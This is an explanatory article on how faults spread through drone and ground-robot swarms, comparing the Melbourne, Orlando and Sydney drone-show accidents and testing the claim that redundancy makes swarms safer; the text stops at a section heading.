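# Cascading failures in drone and ground-robot swarms, and how swarms near people are made safe

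## What a swarm is and how one fault can become a danger to people

A robot swarm is a group of robots whose joint behaviour comes largely from each robot reacting to its neighbours and surroundings. They may be drones, wheeled ground robots or both. Researchers took the idea from bird flocks, fish schools and foraging ants, and engineers now propose swarms for jobs such as searching for missing people, fighting wildfires and carrying things around busy buildings.

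The vehicles in a swarm stay together by reacting to one another, and those reactions can also spread a fault. If one drone misjudges its position, its neighbours may move in response, and then their neighbours, until a working vehicle ends up somewhere dangerous, where it may hit someone. A fault can also harm people by stopping a swarm that was bringing them help.

### Swarms, scripted fleets and separate vehicles

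Many people who say they have seen a drone swarm have seen a light show, and most light shows are scripted fleets. In a scripted fleet, a computer plans the paths in advance and one station supervises all the vehicles. Each drone would keep following its own path if the drone beside it vanished. Vehicles with separate pilots or separate tasks are neither a swarm nor a scripted fleet, even when they fly in the same airspace.

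Official usage blurs these distinctions. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, sets the minimum for a swarm at three drones and includes aerial light shows among existing uses. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's definition is broader. CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022) applies the word to any operation of more than one aircraft "controlled collectively rather than individually", including operations that use pre-defined waypoints. When the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced in 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones, a brigadier described "true swarms" as robots commanded as collaborative groups, which leaves open how the drones coordinate with each other.

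Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, offer a stricter test with six conditions. There must be several agents, of similar kind, producing a group behaviour that an observer can recognise. Each must sense and choose its own actions, they must interact locally, and there must be no leader or outside control. Starlings pass. A drone show fails on agency and on having no leader. Vega and Nowzari also argue that flight paths alone can never settle the matter, because a ring of circling robots looks the same whether a script or a set of local rules produced it. (So a video of drones falling out of the sky does not tell anyone which kind of system failed.)

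Their checklist is probably too strict for safety work. It doesn't count a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles as a single swarm. It also excludes robots that know the group's goal and work towards it, which arguably rules out many of the drone swarms that safety researchers simulate. The looser definition captures whether the members react to one another, which is what matters for the spread of a fault.

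Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole group that results from interaction among its members. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) distinguishes it from collective behaviour in general because an emergent pattern is neither encoded in each robot nor prescribed by a central controller. Four hundred drones drawing a bird from a script are showing collective behaviour that is not emergent. A dangerous arrangement of vehicles can also be emergent, in which case no programmer will find it by reading one robot's code.

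A system can change category during a mission. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose groups that follow a central planner while conditions are good and switch to local rules when the radio link breaks, the planner is overloaded or its commands look corrupt. One cut-off cluster can also swarm while the rest follow the plan. They argue that central control is brittle when communication fails, while pure swarms give up some efficiency and are harder to verify. The trade-off is reasonable, but the members start to depend on each other's reactions when conditions are already bad.

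### The loop that each member runs

There is no single brain in a distributed swarm. Each drone repeats the same short cycle, which Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, break into four steps:

1. The drone reads its sensors, such as satellite positioning and motion sensors, and estimates its own position and velocity.
2. It sends that estimate to the other members and receives theirs.
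3. It computes the differences: how far away the others are and how fast they are moving relative to it.
4. It works out its own movement command from those differences and its goals, and acts on it.

The goals are to make progress towards the destination, to keep a minimum distance from other drones and obstacles, and to stay with the group. Each goal produces a velocity of its own, and the command is roughly their weighted sum:

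velocity = (towards the destination) + (away from anything too close) + (towards neighbours too far off)

These terms often conflict. If a tree is directly ahead, the destination term points into the tree, the avoidance term points around it, and a neighbour on the far side may add another pull. Designers tune the weights so that the sum is safe in normal conditions.

This basic loop doesn't check a neighbour's reported position against its real one. A false report goes into the sum like any other and can outweigh the avoidance term. In simulation, Yao and colleagues found that one member's wrong position could steer a healthy neighbour into an obstacle. In some swarms, members watch their neighbours with cameras instead of exchanging positions by radio. This removes the false reports, but members still react to their neighbours' movements.

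### From fault to harm

Safety engineers use four words for the stages of an accident. A fault is a defect, and a failure is the resulting loss of a function. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, and harm is injury or damage to health.

Usage varies slightly. IEC's *fault* (2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state. It notes that a fault results from an earlier failure or from a deficiency in, for example, design or maintenance. Under this definition, the chain has no natural starting point, so an investigator has to choose one. IEC's *harm* (2013) includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury, but injury is the main concern for swarms near people.

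In an invented example, three drones, A, B and C, are searching a hillside in a line from west to east, 20 metres apart. A footpath runs north between A and B, ten metres from each, and rescuers are climbing it, so no drone should hover over it. Drone A spots a rucksack and uses its camera to hold still above it while the operator studies the picture. B and C keep formation alongside.

The fault is a damaged antenna connector on A. A's position estimate begins to drift, and soon A is broadcasting a position eight metres west of its true one. The failure is that A can no longer locate itself correctly. B now computes a gap of 28 metres instead of the intended 20, and moves eight metres west to correct it. C follows B, also moving eight metres west.

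B is now two metres from the middle of the path, above the rescuers. A and B are 12 metres apart, though both compute 20. These are hazards, but nobody has been harmed yet. Harm would take a further event, such as a gust that pushes A and B into each other, or a motor failure in B, which would have fallen on empty grass a minute earlier but could now hit the rescuers.

B has no fault. Its sensors, radio and software all worked as their designers intended. C is even further removed from the original fault, because it responded to B's position, which was correct. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the same progression from one robot through its neighbours to a swarm-level hazard in *AERoS*, a process for assuring the safety of swarms. They caution that real sequences are much harder to separate into distinct events and causes.

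### Cascade, common cause or coincidence

Several vehicles can fail together without the failure having spread between them. In a cascade, the failure of one member causes or worsens the failure of others. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, a page of definitions from disaster research, includes one in which each event causes the next and all of them trace back to the same initial event. In a common-cause failure, one outside condition or shared error, such as a burst of radio interference or a bad software update, makes several members fail, and none of them causes another to fail. Two drones may also fail on the same afternoon by coincidence, for example if one hits a bird and the other has an old battery.

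Two failures form a cascade if the second vehicle would not have failed had the first stayed healthy. If A's antenna had worked, B would have stayed ten metres from the path, so B's excursion was part of a cascade. If interference had instead corrupted every drone's position at once, repairing A would not have prevented B's failure, and the two failures would have shared a cause. If the second vehicle would have failed anyway and the failures share no cause, they are a coincidence.

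Statistics alone cannot distinguish a cascade from a common-cause failure. Primatech's *Understanding Dependent Failures in Process Safety*, a consultancy's technical note, calls failures dependent when the failure of another component, or a common cause, changes the likelihood that a given component fails. In both cases, the records show that B fails more often on the days when A fails. To tell the two apart, investigators must know the mechanism or be able to rerun the day with A repaired. Simulation allows that rerun, which is one reason so much of the evidence on cascades in self-organising swarms comes from simulations. After a real accident, investigators have to infer the mechanism from flight logs.

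The test also has to be applied to a specific failure at a specific moment. Suppose a gust is pushing ten drones towards a wall, and two of them collide and knock down a third that would have hit the wall five seconds later. The third drone would have failed anyway, but the collision brought it down. The answer can therefore differ from one pair of vehicles to the next within a single accident. In this example, the gust was a common cause for most of the ten drones and the start of a cascade for one. The failures in the investigated drone-display accidents need to be sorted in the same way.

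A shared design can make a failure even harder to classify. If every member runs the same software and that software accepts whatever a neighbour reports, they all share a weakness, but it has no effect until one member reports something false. By the test, the resulting failure is still a cascade, and the shared design explains why it spreads beyond the first neighbour.

Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Wider spacing, or less trust in neighbours' reports, can interrupt a cascade but does little against a storm that hits every vehicle. Spare vehicles are also less effective protection against common-cause failures. According to a note in the IEC definition, the potential for such failures reduces the effectiveness of redundancy.

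### What passes between members, and how people come to harm

The simplest way for a fault to spread is through physical contact. Phadke and Medrano mention in *Increasing Operational Resiliency of UAV Swarms* that a failing drone could crash into others as it falls. In their own flight experiments, they limited the number of drones in the air partly because the airflow from one can disturb another. Faults can spread this way even if the drones don't communicate or react to each other, so scripted fleets are as vulnerable to it as swarms.

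Movement responses can spread through a swarm only if its members react to one another. When one vehicle moves, or seems to, its neighbours adjust, and then their own neighbours adjust in turn. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulation.

Information covers the rest of what members tell each other: that a corridor is clear, that someone has already searched a field, or that the operator has ordered a return. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, argues in *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* that one drone's misperception can cascade across a swarm unless the others have a way to discount it. The argument is plausible but not backed by test results. Missing information can also do damage. Phadke and Medrano point out that followers may lose their connection when a leader fails.

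A fault can spread by more than one route in the same incident. On the hillside, it spread from A to B through false information, then from B to C through movement. Checking whether broadcasts were true might have stopped the fault at B, but would have detected nothing wrong in what B sent to C.

The swarm may then hurt people by striking them or by getting in their way, as when robots block an exit. The CAA notes that adding aircraft does not necessarily increase the energy with which a falling swarm hits a person, but does affect how likely it is to hit one.

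The other way a fault can endanger people is by keeping help from arriving. On the hillside, C's move west leaves an eight-metre strip at the eastern edge unwatched, and a casualty lying there may go unseen. This danger grows as people come to rely on the machines. In Tucson, Arizona, the police and fire departments now send drones to emergency calls and expect them on scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). Once dispatchers plan around such an arrival time, a grounded fleet is a safety problem even though its drones cannot hit anyone.

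### The missions

The missions considered here are search and rescue, medical delivery, firefighting and work in crowded buildings. Publicity for them uses the word "swarm" freely, so it is worth checking what coordinates the vehicles in each case.

Draganfly (2026), a Canadian drone maker, announced that Search and Rescue Sweden will deploy Draganfly drones with a sensor that locates mobile phones, after joint tests at the company's flight facility. The company describes drones that carry the sensor and relay data to ground teams, with no coordination among the drones. Because the drones operate separately, a fault in one removes only that drone from the search, unless something else links them.

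Medical delivery is the clearest example of the second kind of harm, because a defibrillator that arrives late is of little use. Drones that each fly their own route from depot to patient are independent vehicles, however many are in the air. Cascades become a concern when the drones travel as a group. Yao and colleagues' worked example is a delivery mission flown by a group of five drones, but it was simulated and the cargo was not specifically medical.

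The boldest claims about swarms come from firefighting. KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) reports that the California company Seneca builds large drones "designed to work in a swarm", and that five of them can carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of finished foam. So far they have flown only on prescribed burns in California, with support from the company's staff. The fire department in Aspen, Colorado, hopes to start its own program as early as 2027. Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years' experience, told KJZZ that he had yet to see any results. TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (2026) describes a system in which firefighters direct the autonomous drones. Neither article describes the drones reacting to one another, so "swarm" here may mean little more than several aircraft sent to the same fire.

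A trial near Nîmes in France was centralised. AVweb's *Airbus Tests Multi-Aircraft Aerial Firefighting System* reports that drones and a light aeroplane sent imagery to a mobile command post, which combined it with terrain, wind and the positions of firefighters on the ground. Airbus then used the combined picture to send flight paths and drop points to a helicopter and to a test aircraft standing in for a water bomber. The four drones did not form a swarm, but a fault could still spread through the shared picture, because a wrong position for a ground crew could mislead every aircraft that relies on it.

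The one clear example of a self-organising swarm among these missions is a research case set in crowded buildings. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the case of a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 attendees, where robots collect, store and return jackets. Each robot has only the data from its own sensors and from nearby robots over short-range radio. The laboratory version measures four metres by four and has a matching simulation. Large robot groups in commercial buildings tend to be centrally controlled instead. The warehouse systems that Zhou and Hunt cite use a central planner to route hundreds of robots, and TII notes that warehouse drones, also under central control, often operate in areas that people may not enter.

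## Three drone-display accidents: shared causes and chain reactions

The best-documented failures of large drone groups happened at light shows in Melbourne in 2023, Orlando in 2024 and Sydney in 2026. All three shows used scripted fleets, in which drones do not react to their neighbours, so a fault could spread from one drone to another mainly by physical contact.

The evidence is most complete for Melbourne, because Australian investigators have published a final report on it. American investigators have issued only a preliminary report on Orlando. For Sydney, there is little beyond the operator's statements and what bystanders told reporters.

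### Melbourne: wind above the limit

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off beside Victoria Harbour for a show linked to a football match, and 427 of them ended up in the water. In its July 2025 report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the flight from flight logs, harbour cameras and a recording of the pilot's screen.

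Each drone weighed 725 grams and followed its own list of timed waypoints, passing as close as 1.5 metres to its neighbours. None had collision-avoidance sensors, so safety depended on every drone being in its planned position on time. The manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second.

Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind speed of 7 metres per second on the ground. The pilot asked about conditions at show height, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone first to check those conditions, but the pilot did not know about that option and neither of the crew's checklists mentioned it.

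They were also short of time. The port authority had allowed 15 minutes for a ten-minute show and had refused a later slot. The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show clear of a boat's mast, with help from a colleague on the phone. The last item on the checklist was about the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified". (It may have been a joke.)

The last column below classifies each step as a common cause or a cascade, based on whether a drone would have failed anyway. The ATSB did not classify the steps this way.

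| Time | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch | None yet |
| Before 18:31:11 | The wind passes the limit and 123 drones report errors, mostly for being out of position | Common cause |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet sets off automatically for the show area, where the wind is stronger | Common cause |
| By 18:31:33 | Drones in the upper layers fall into the lower layers and collide | Cascade |
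| 18:31:48 | A command to hold position reaches the connected drones; the first autopilot failures appear | Unknown for the autopilot failures |
| During the move | The wind reaches 18.5 metres per second; at least 11 drones cross the geofence | Probably common cause |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground control station loses contact with almost 400 drones | Unknown |
| During and after the hold | Most of the fleet sinks into the harbour | Mostly common cause |

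Wind accounts for most of the loss. Damoda's log analysis found up to 397 drones out of position at once. In the surviving logs, the motors were at full throttle and the drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees. At that angle, only about 60 per cent of the thrust points upwards. When the pilot ordered the fleet to hold position, the motors could not both resist the wind and keep the drones up, so the drones sank.

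The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes, but the screen recording suggests a different cause. Most drones were still in the hold mode ordered by the pilot when the station lost contact with them, and they came down because they lacked the power to hold position.

The collisions were a cascade within this larger failure. A drone in a lower layer might have flown on for a while if another had not fallen onto it. But about 85 per cent of the fleet was lost, so many of the struck drones would probably have gone into the water anyway. That percentage is only a rough guide because it includes the struck drones. The ATSB gives no count of collisions.

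It also does not establish why the station lost contact with so many drones in 20 seconds. Landing in the harbour would have cut the connection, but some links may have failed earlier. The order matters because a drone out of contact cannot receive a new command. When the copilot asked whether the drones could land, the pilot replied that they were offline and could not be selected.

The investigators ruled out a takeover. The positions on the screen matched the camera footage, which would not have happened if someone had been sending the drones false satellite signals. Every command the drones received came from the pilot or from their own programmed logic.

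Official accounts of the Melbourne accident that mention a cascade don't necessarily describe a chain reaction. In ATSB's news release *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), Chief Commissioner Angus Mitchell described drones colliding "as the errors cascaded". The errors were messages accumulating on the pilot's screen, which would happen with either a common cause or a chain reaction.

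### What the Melbourne pilot could not see

Damoda's software displayed the highest estimated wind speed in the top right-hand corner of the screen throughout the flight. The operator had received this version, the third, about three months earlier. It estimated the wind from how far the drones were leaning, how fast their motors were turning and how far they were from their planned positions.

Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the readout existed. The operator had given no formal training on the new version, although at least one of its other pilots knew about the feature. The readout passed the limit about half a minute before the fleet set off for the show area. Both crew members told investigators they would have ended the show if they had noticed.

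The software gave no sound, flashing light or pop-up to alert the pilot when the wind exceeded the limit. The ATSB classed this as a factor that increased risk, but not as a contributing cause. It reasoned that an alert would have had to make the crew aware of both the readout and the exceedance, and that nobody could determine whether it would have done so. That seems a little strict, since the crew could have understood a plainly worded warning without knowing about the readout. The ATSB still recommended that Damoda add an alert, and Damoda said it was considering one.

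The screen also gave the pilot a poor picture of the group. The software sorted errors by drone and by urgency, and it used blue, meaning that the pilot should watch the drone, for one that was only out of position. That is sensible for a single drone, but well over a hundred were out of position within a minute of launch. The group was failing, and the display still presented each drone as a minor problem. The crew saw the messages but did not connect them with the wind. The list was too long to fit on the screen, and a status window covered the map, so the pilot could not see on the computer where the drones were going.

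The exclusion zone, a strip of cleared space between the drones and the public, was also too narrow. The operator's rules required a 70-metre zone for a show at a height of 120 metres. The pilot had raised the show to 126 metres, above the permitted height, to clear the boat's mast, and the zone beside a public jetty was only 47 to 54 metres wide. The ATSB calculated that a drone flying at full speed with a tailwind of twice the limit would have needed more than 100 metres. It could not tell whether any drone left the zone.

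People were on the launch side as well. Four minutes before launch, the pilot had agreed to let some of the client's staff through to watch. About 50 seconds into the flight, the pilot warned those nearby that drones might fall on them.

The operator has since required two approved pilots at every show, wind tests with single drones, and several points during the launch at which the crew can stop it. These measures address the common cause. They would do little to protect a drone from another falling towards it, but this should happen much less often if the fleet stays on the ground in strong wind.

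### Orlando: a missing file and a misplaced fence

The Orlando accident shows that a chain of collisions can start in calm weather. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements was flying a holiday show over Lake Eola when drones began hitting each other. One struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, the child was a seven-year-old boy who needed emergency surgery.

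The official account is the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It was still marked preliminary in November 2025, so its findings could change.

The crew had set out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. About five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed problems, which left 498. When these took off, their layers rose unevenly. Nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned. The drones evidently had some paths to follow, since most finished the show. The NTSB has not linked the restart to the missing file.

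As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, they shifted position and height, and some collided and lost control. Several fell to the ground, and video shows one speeding towards the audience. The pilot judged it safest to let the show continue, and the remaining drones landed without further trouble.

The missing file was a common cause, and the collisions then turned it into a cascade. Collisions probably caused a much larger share of the losses here than in Melbourne. The nearest airport recorded a wind of only 6 knots, about 3 metres per second, and most of the fleet flew to the end despite the missing file, so a drone that was not hit had a good chance of landing safely.

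The size of the cascade is uncertain. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, the police recovered one, and five are thought to be in the lake, for a total of about 48. The NTSB has not said how many of these were in the first collisions and how many collided with one that was already falling. Nor has it said whether the drone that hit the child had already collided with another.

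The child was within reach partly because the fence was in the wrong place. Sky Elements found from the aircraft logs that the whole show had been rotated by 7 degrees, and the NTSB reports that this brought the fence too close to the audience. A rotation of that size would move a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further.

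The fence appears to have turned with the show. If so, one alignment error moved both the drones and the barrier that was supposed to keep them away from people. A fence protects best against errors that don't also affect its own position. If it takes its position from the show file, it will end up in the wrong place along with the show, and every drone may still register as inside it.

After the accident, Sky Elements proposed more time on site before shows, extra pilot training, and an on-call check by the chief pilot or a deputy that every preparatory step is complete. The check addresses the missing file most directly, provided the checker can see what is on the drones. Before the show, the crew had confirmed that the software matched on all the show computers.

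### Sydney: an explanation without a finding

There is less evidence of a cascade in the Sydney accident than in either of the others, although it is the one people most often call a cascade. It happened at Cockle Bay on 25 May 2026, during a Vivid Sydney festival display of about 1,000 drones.

On its investigation page, ATSB (2026) states that 89 drones were lost in "water and ground collisions" and that nobody was hurt. It lists a data-link problem among the accident's categories, but this is an initial label, not a finding about the cause. The ATSB expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and by early October it had not published a final report. According to DroneXL, 83 drones fell into the water and six came down on the boardwalk. City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* also reports that 83 fell into the water, with others landing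 on nearby structures.

Skymagic, the British operator, attributes the accident to an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. The company says the change had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off. It says the change made the drones' positions less accurate, and some began failsafe landings. Others reached the geofence, shut down and fell into the water.

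According to a further statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the pilots halted the fleet in the air, assessed it and then sent the unaffected drones home. Nelson (2026) reports in *Earth-Bound* that Skymagic's head of operations said early indications pointed to no foul play, but that the company was still investigating all possibilities.

The word "cascading" comes from a man who worked at the harbour. Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* quotes him most fully. He says that drones began dropping on the southern side of the bay and that "from there it was a cascading failure". Nelson then uses the phrase without attribution, writing that a technical fault had caused a cascading failure, so a bystander's description seems to have become part of the stated cause within a week.

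What he saw fits both explanations. The drones would have dropped one after another if one falling drone had hit another, but also if interference had reached the southern side first or if each drone had triggered its own landing when its position became too uncertain. If Skymagic is right about the radio, most of the 89 drones came down for the same reason, so saving the first would not have saved the rest.

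The operator's explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for the more than 900 drones that flew in the same harbour and did not come down. The interference may have been local, or some drones may have had a clearer view of the satellites. A few drones may instead have failed and hit others as they fell. The flight logs could settle this if they show when each drone's position became unreliable and whether the drone had already been hit. The ATSB plans to review telemetry and video.

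Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to people. The organisers told SBS News that, to their knowledge, no drone landed outside the exclusion zone, and Skymagic says none escaped the safety boundary. The harbour worker thought the drones were well outside their flying zones and said one fell within metres of people he was with. Another worker described drones nearly hitting staff on the wharf. A witness in The New Daily (2026) said the falling drones "sent people running".

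Both sides could be right if workers were standing inside the boundary or close to its edge. A geofence that cuts the motors protects people outside the boundary by dropping drones inside it, so the space below has to be empty. The investigation still has to establish where these workers were standing and whether they were allowed there.

DroneXL credits Skymagic with a failsafe that "worked as designed" but argues that a busy harbour is full of radio sources and that a better site survey would have caught the problem. That criticism is reasonable if radio interference was the cause, which no investigator has confirmed. DroneXL also claims that all three accidents involved positioning and communications problems, but the evidence does not fit this. Backup positioning would not have helped in Melbourne, where the ATSB ruled out satellite interference and found that the wind had overpowered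 the drones, or in Orlando, where the known errors were in the crew's instructions about where the drones should fly.

The organisers had planned 22 drone shows over 11 nights, according to the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. They replaced the remaining shows with fireworks.

### The three accidents compared

| | Melbourne, 2023 | Orlando, 2024 | Sydney, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
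| Drones lost | 427 of 500 | About 48 of 498 | 89 of about 1,000 |
| Trigger | Wind above the drones' limit | Final flight paths not sent; show out of line | Not established; the operator cites a change in radio conditions |
| What spread from drone to drone | Collisions, though wind explains most losses | Collisions, probably behind most losses | Unknown |
| Barrier that failed | Wind check before launch; exclusion zone too narrow | Check of the files before launch; fence too close to the audience | Unknown; pre-flight checks did not reveal the problem |
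| People exposed | Crew and guests at the launch site; anyone on the public jetty | The audience; one child seriously injured | People on and near the wharf; no injuries |
| Quality of the evidence | Final report | Preliminary report | Operator's statements and witnesses |

A single drone can cause a serious injury if it falls where people are, so the number lost is a poor guide to the danger. Melbourne lost almost nine times as many drones as Orlando, but nearly all came down over closed water. Orlando lost the fewest of the three shows but is the only one with a recorded serious injury, because its fence left the audience within the drones' reach.

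In both accidents with known causes, a single mistake affected hundreds of drones before any of them collided. One launch decision put 500 drones into the same wind, and one missing file left 498 without their final paths. Drones that were already out of place and flying close together then collided. The larger the fleet, the more drones one such mistake can affect.

### From light shows to swarms

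These accidents can seem like evidence about swarms, partly because of the terms used to describe drone fleets. The ATSB consistently calls the Melbourne fleet a swarm. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?*, an engineering magazine explainer, describes displays as choreographed groups but traces public awareness of coordinated fleets to a 2012 talk about robots that flock and sense each other.

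Some of the lessons also apply to swarms, where falling drones and shared causes of failure are as dangerous as in scripted fleets. If every member lands when it loses its position, a patch of interference can bring down a whole group. A swarm supervisor who receives a separate message about each vehicle could miss the state of the group, as the Melbourne pilot did.

The accidents cannot show how a fault spreads when vehicles react to each other. The Melbourne drones had no way of detecting that a neighbour was out of place, whereas members of a swarm would detect it and react. A drone that sensed another falling towards it might move aside and survive, but it might also move into the path of a third drone, which would then have to dodge as well.

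Even the effect of the wind is hard to predict. If a steady wind pushed every member of a swarm three metres east, the gaps between them would stay the same, so the rules for keeping formation would not correct the drift. If the wind were stronger higher up, as it was in Melbourne, the upper drones would drift further than the lower ones and the gaps would change. Lower drones that could have held their places might then leave them to follow their neighbours.

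Drones in light shows are probably more likely to collide with each other than drones on search missions, few of which would need to fly 1.5 metres apart in stacked layers. But light shows may be less dangerous to people, because operators can choose a harbour, close it for a quarter of an hour and keep the audience at a distance. Swarms that search for casualties or work in a crowded building have to operate close to people, so in a failure like the one in Melbourne, where drones fell into the water, they could fall on someone.

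The accidents also do not give a failure rate, because calculating one would require a count of the shows that had no accident. The Melbourne pilot alone had flown more than 30 shows without incident.

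## Does having many robots make a swarm safer?

A common argument for swarms is that a group can lose some of its members and carry on. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo make it in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009), where they call redundancy one of the essential benefits of a robot swarm: if one robot breaks down, another can repair it or take over its task. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in numbers*, observed that researchers often assert this robustness and less often back it up with analysis. In full, the argument runs:

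1. The members are interchangeable, so any of them can do a missing member's work.
2. They fail independently of each other.
3. A member that fails does no harm to the rest.
4. Therefore, a swarm with members to spare can tolerate losing a few.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but each is false for some swarms. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small wheeled robots in laboratories.

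### The arithmetic when everything goes right

Suppose a search needs eight drones and the team sends ten. Each drone has a 0.95 chance of lasting the whole mission, and one drone's failure has no effect on the others. The mission succeeds if ten, nine or eight drones last:

0.5987 + 0.3151 + 0.0746 ≈ 0.988

Engineers call a swarm that needs at least eight of its ten drones a k-out-of-N system, with k = 8 and N = 10. Without the two spares, all eight drones would have to last, and the chance of success would be only 0.66. Redundancy is very effective when the assumptions behind this calculation hold.

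The table shows what happens to this invented mission when they don't. A relay is a drone that connects the others to their operator, and a shared event is one that disables every drone at once.

| Team | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drones, eight needed | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| The same ten, plus one relay that they all need | 0.939 | 6.1% |
| Ten drones, with a 2% chance of a shared event | 0.969 | 3.1% |
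| Twelve drones, eight needed, no shared event | 0.9998 | 0.02% |
| Twelve drones, with a 2% chance of a shared event | 0.980 | 2.0% |

### Members that nobody can replace

The robots in some teams are nearly interchangeable. *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (Boldrer, Krátký and Saska, 2025) describes a method tested in outdoor flights with up to 11 drones. All the drones follow the same looping path over the search area, and each adjusts its progress to stay spread out from two neighbours. Every drone passes over the whole area, so no patch of ground depends on a particular drone.

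Even this team has a minimum size. For a rectangular area measuring 2A by 2B, and drones that can each see a distance r, the method guarantees finding a moving target only if the number of drones is greater than

π / arcsin(r / √(A² + B²))

For an area 200 metres square and a range of 30 metres, that means at least 15 drones. If a team of 15 loses one, the other 14 can still fly over the whole area, but they might miss a lost walker who keeps moving. To tolerate losses, a team has to start with more than the minimum.

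Other teams depend on specialists. *Resilient UAV Swarms* (Phadke and Medrano, 2023) describes a design in which one high-flying aircraft connects a group of small quadcopters to a distant ground station. A spare quadcopter cannot replace that aircraft. If the aircraft has the same 0.95 chance of lasting as every other drone, the mission's chance of success cannot exceed 0.95, however many quadcopters it has. A team whose members carry different sensors also needs a spare of each kind.

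### One event that disables every drone

The 2% in the table could represent a gale like the one that overpowered most of the Melbourne fleet. It cuts the chance of success from 0.988 to 0.969, which nearly triples the chance of failure.

Extra drones barely help. Two more would reduce the risk of independent failures from 1.2% to 0.02%, but the total risk would still be just over 2%, and no number of drones could bring it below about 2%. Phadke and Medrano note that a local disturbance that brought down one drone may bring down the next, so sending in replacements may not help either.

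Removing the central computer from a swarm removes one shared cause of failure, but identical robots still share their software, their weather and often their radio band. Winfield and Nembrini therefore seem to go too far when they argue that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because it has no chain of command. Their analysis covered only faults inside individual robots and left outside disturbances to other work.

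### Dead motors and working signals

Whether a failed robot harms the rest of the swarm depends on how it fails. Winfield and Nembrini examined a swarm designed to gather round a beacon, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence, and a robot that loses touch with too many neighbours turns back.

One study considered six faults: in the motors, the radio, the obstacle sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system and the whole robot. It assessed how each fault, if a few robots had it, would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together or moving to a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect. These were qualitative judgements, supported by simulation and some laboratory work.

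All six serious cases involved robots that had stopped travelling but stayed in contact with the others. The least harmful fault was the total failure of a robot.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), measured this effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The swarm had to travel to an infrared beacon, but no robot could tell which way the beacon lay. Each could detect only whether the beacon's light was reaching it or another robot was in the way. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this small difference moved the whole group towards the beacon, as long as there were at least five robots.

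The robots flashed infrared signals to stay together. Any robot that had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turned towards the flashes around it.

A robot that loses all power stops flashing, so the others treat it as an obstacle, steer around it and leave it behind. A robot whose motors fail keeps flashing, which draws its neighbours back after they move off towards the beacon. The swarm gets away only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull. In one trial, a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the failed one.

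Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times and timed how long the swarm took to get clear:

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot without power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots without power | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

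The times varied a lot between runs, so the small delay from one robot without power could be due to chance. The delay from dead motors is much too large to be chance. Even in the six successful runs with two robots with dead motors, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

Even a robot that fails completely can disrupt the swarm. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated robots that follow each other by sight and found that healthy robots clustered around stuck ones. A robot guided by a camera reacts to its neighbour's body, so a neighbour that has lost all power could hold it back as much as one that has lost only its motors.

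None of these experiments on stuck robots used drones. A drone that loses all power falls out of the group, although it may hit something on the way down. The closest equivalent to a robot with dead motors is probably a drone that can still hover and broadcast but can no longer travel.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

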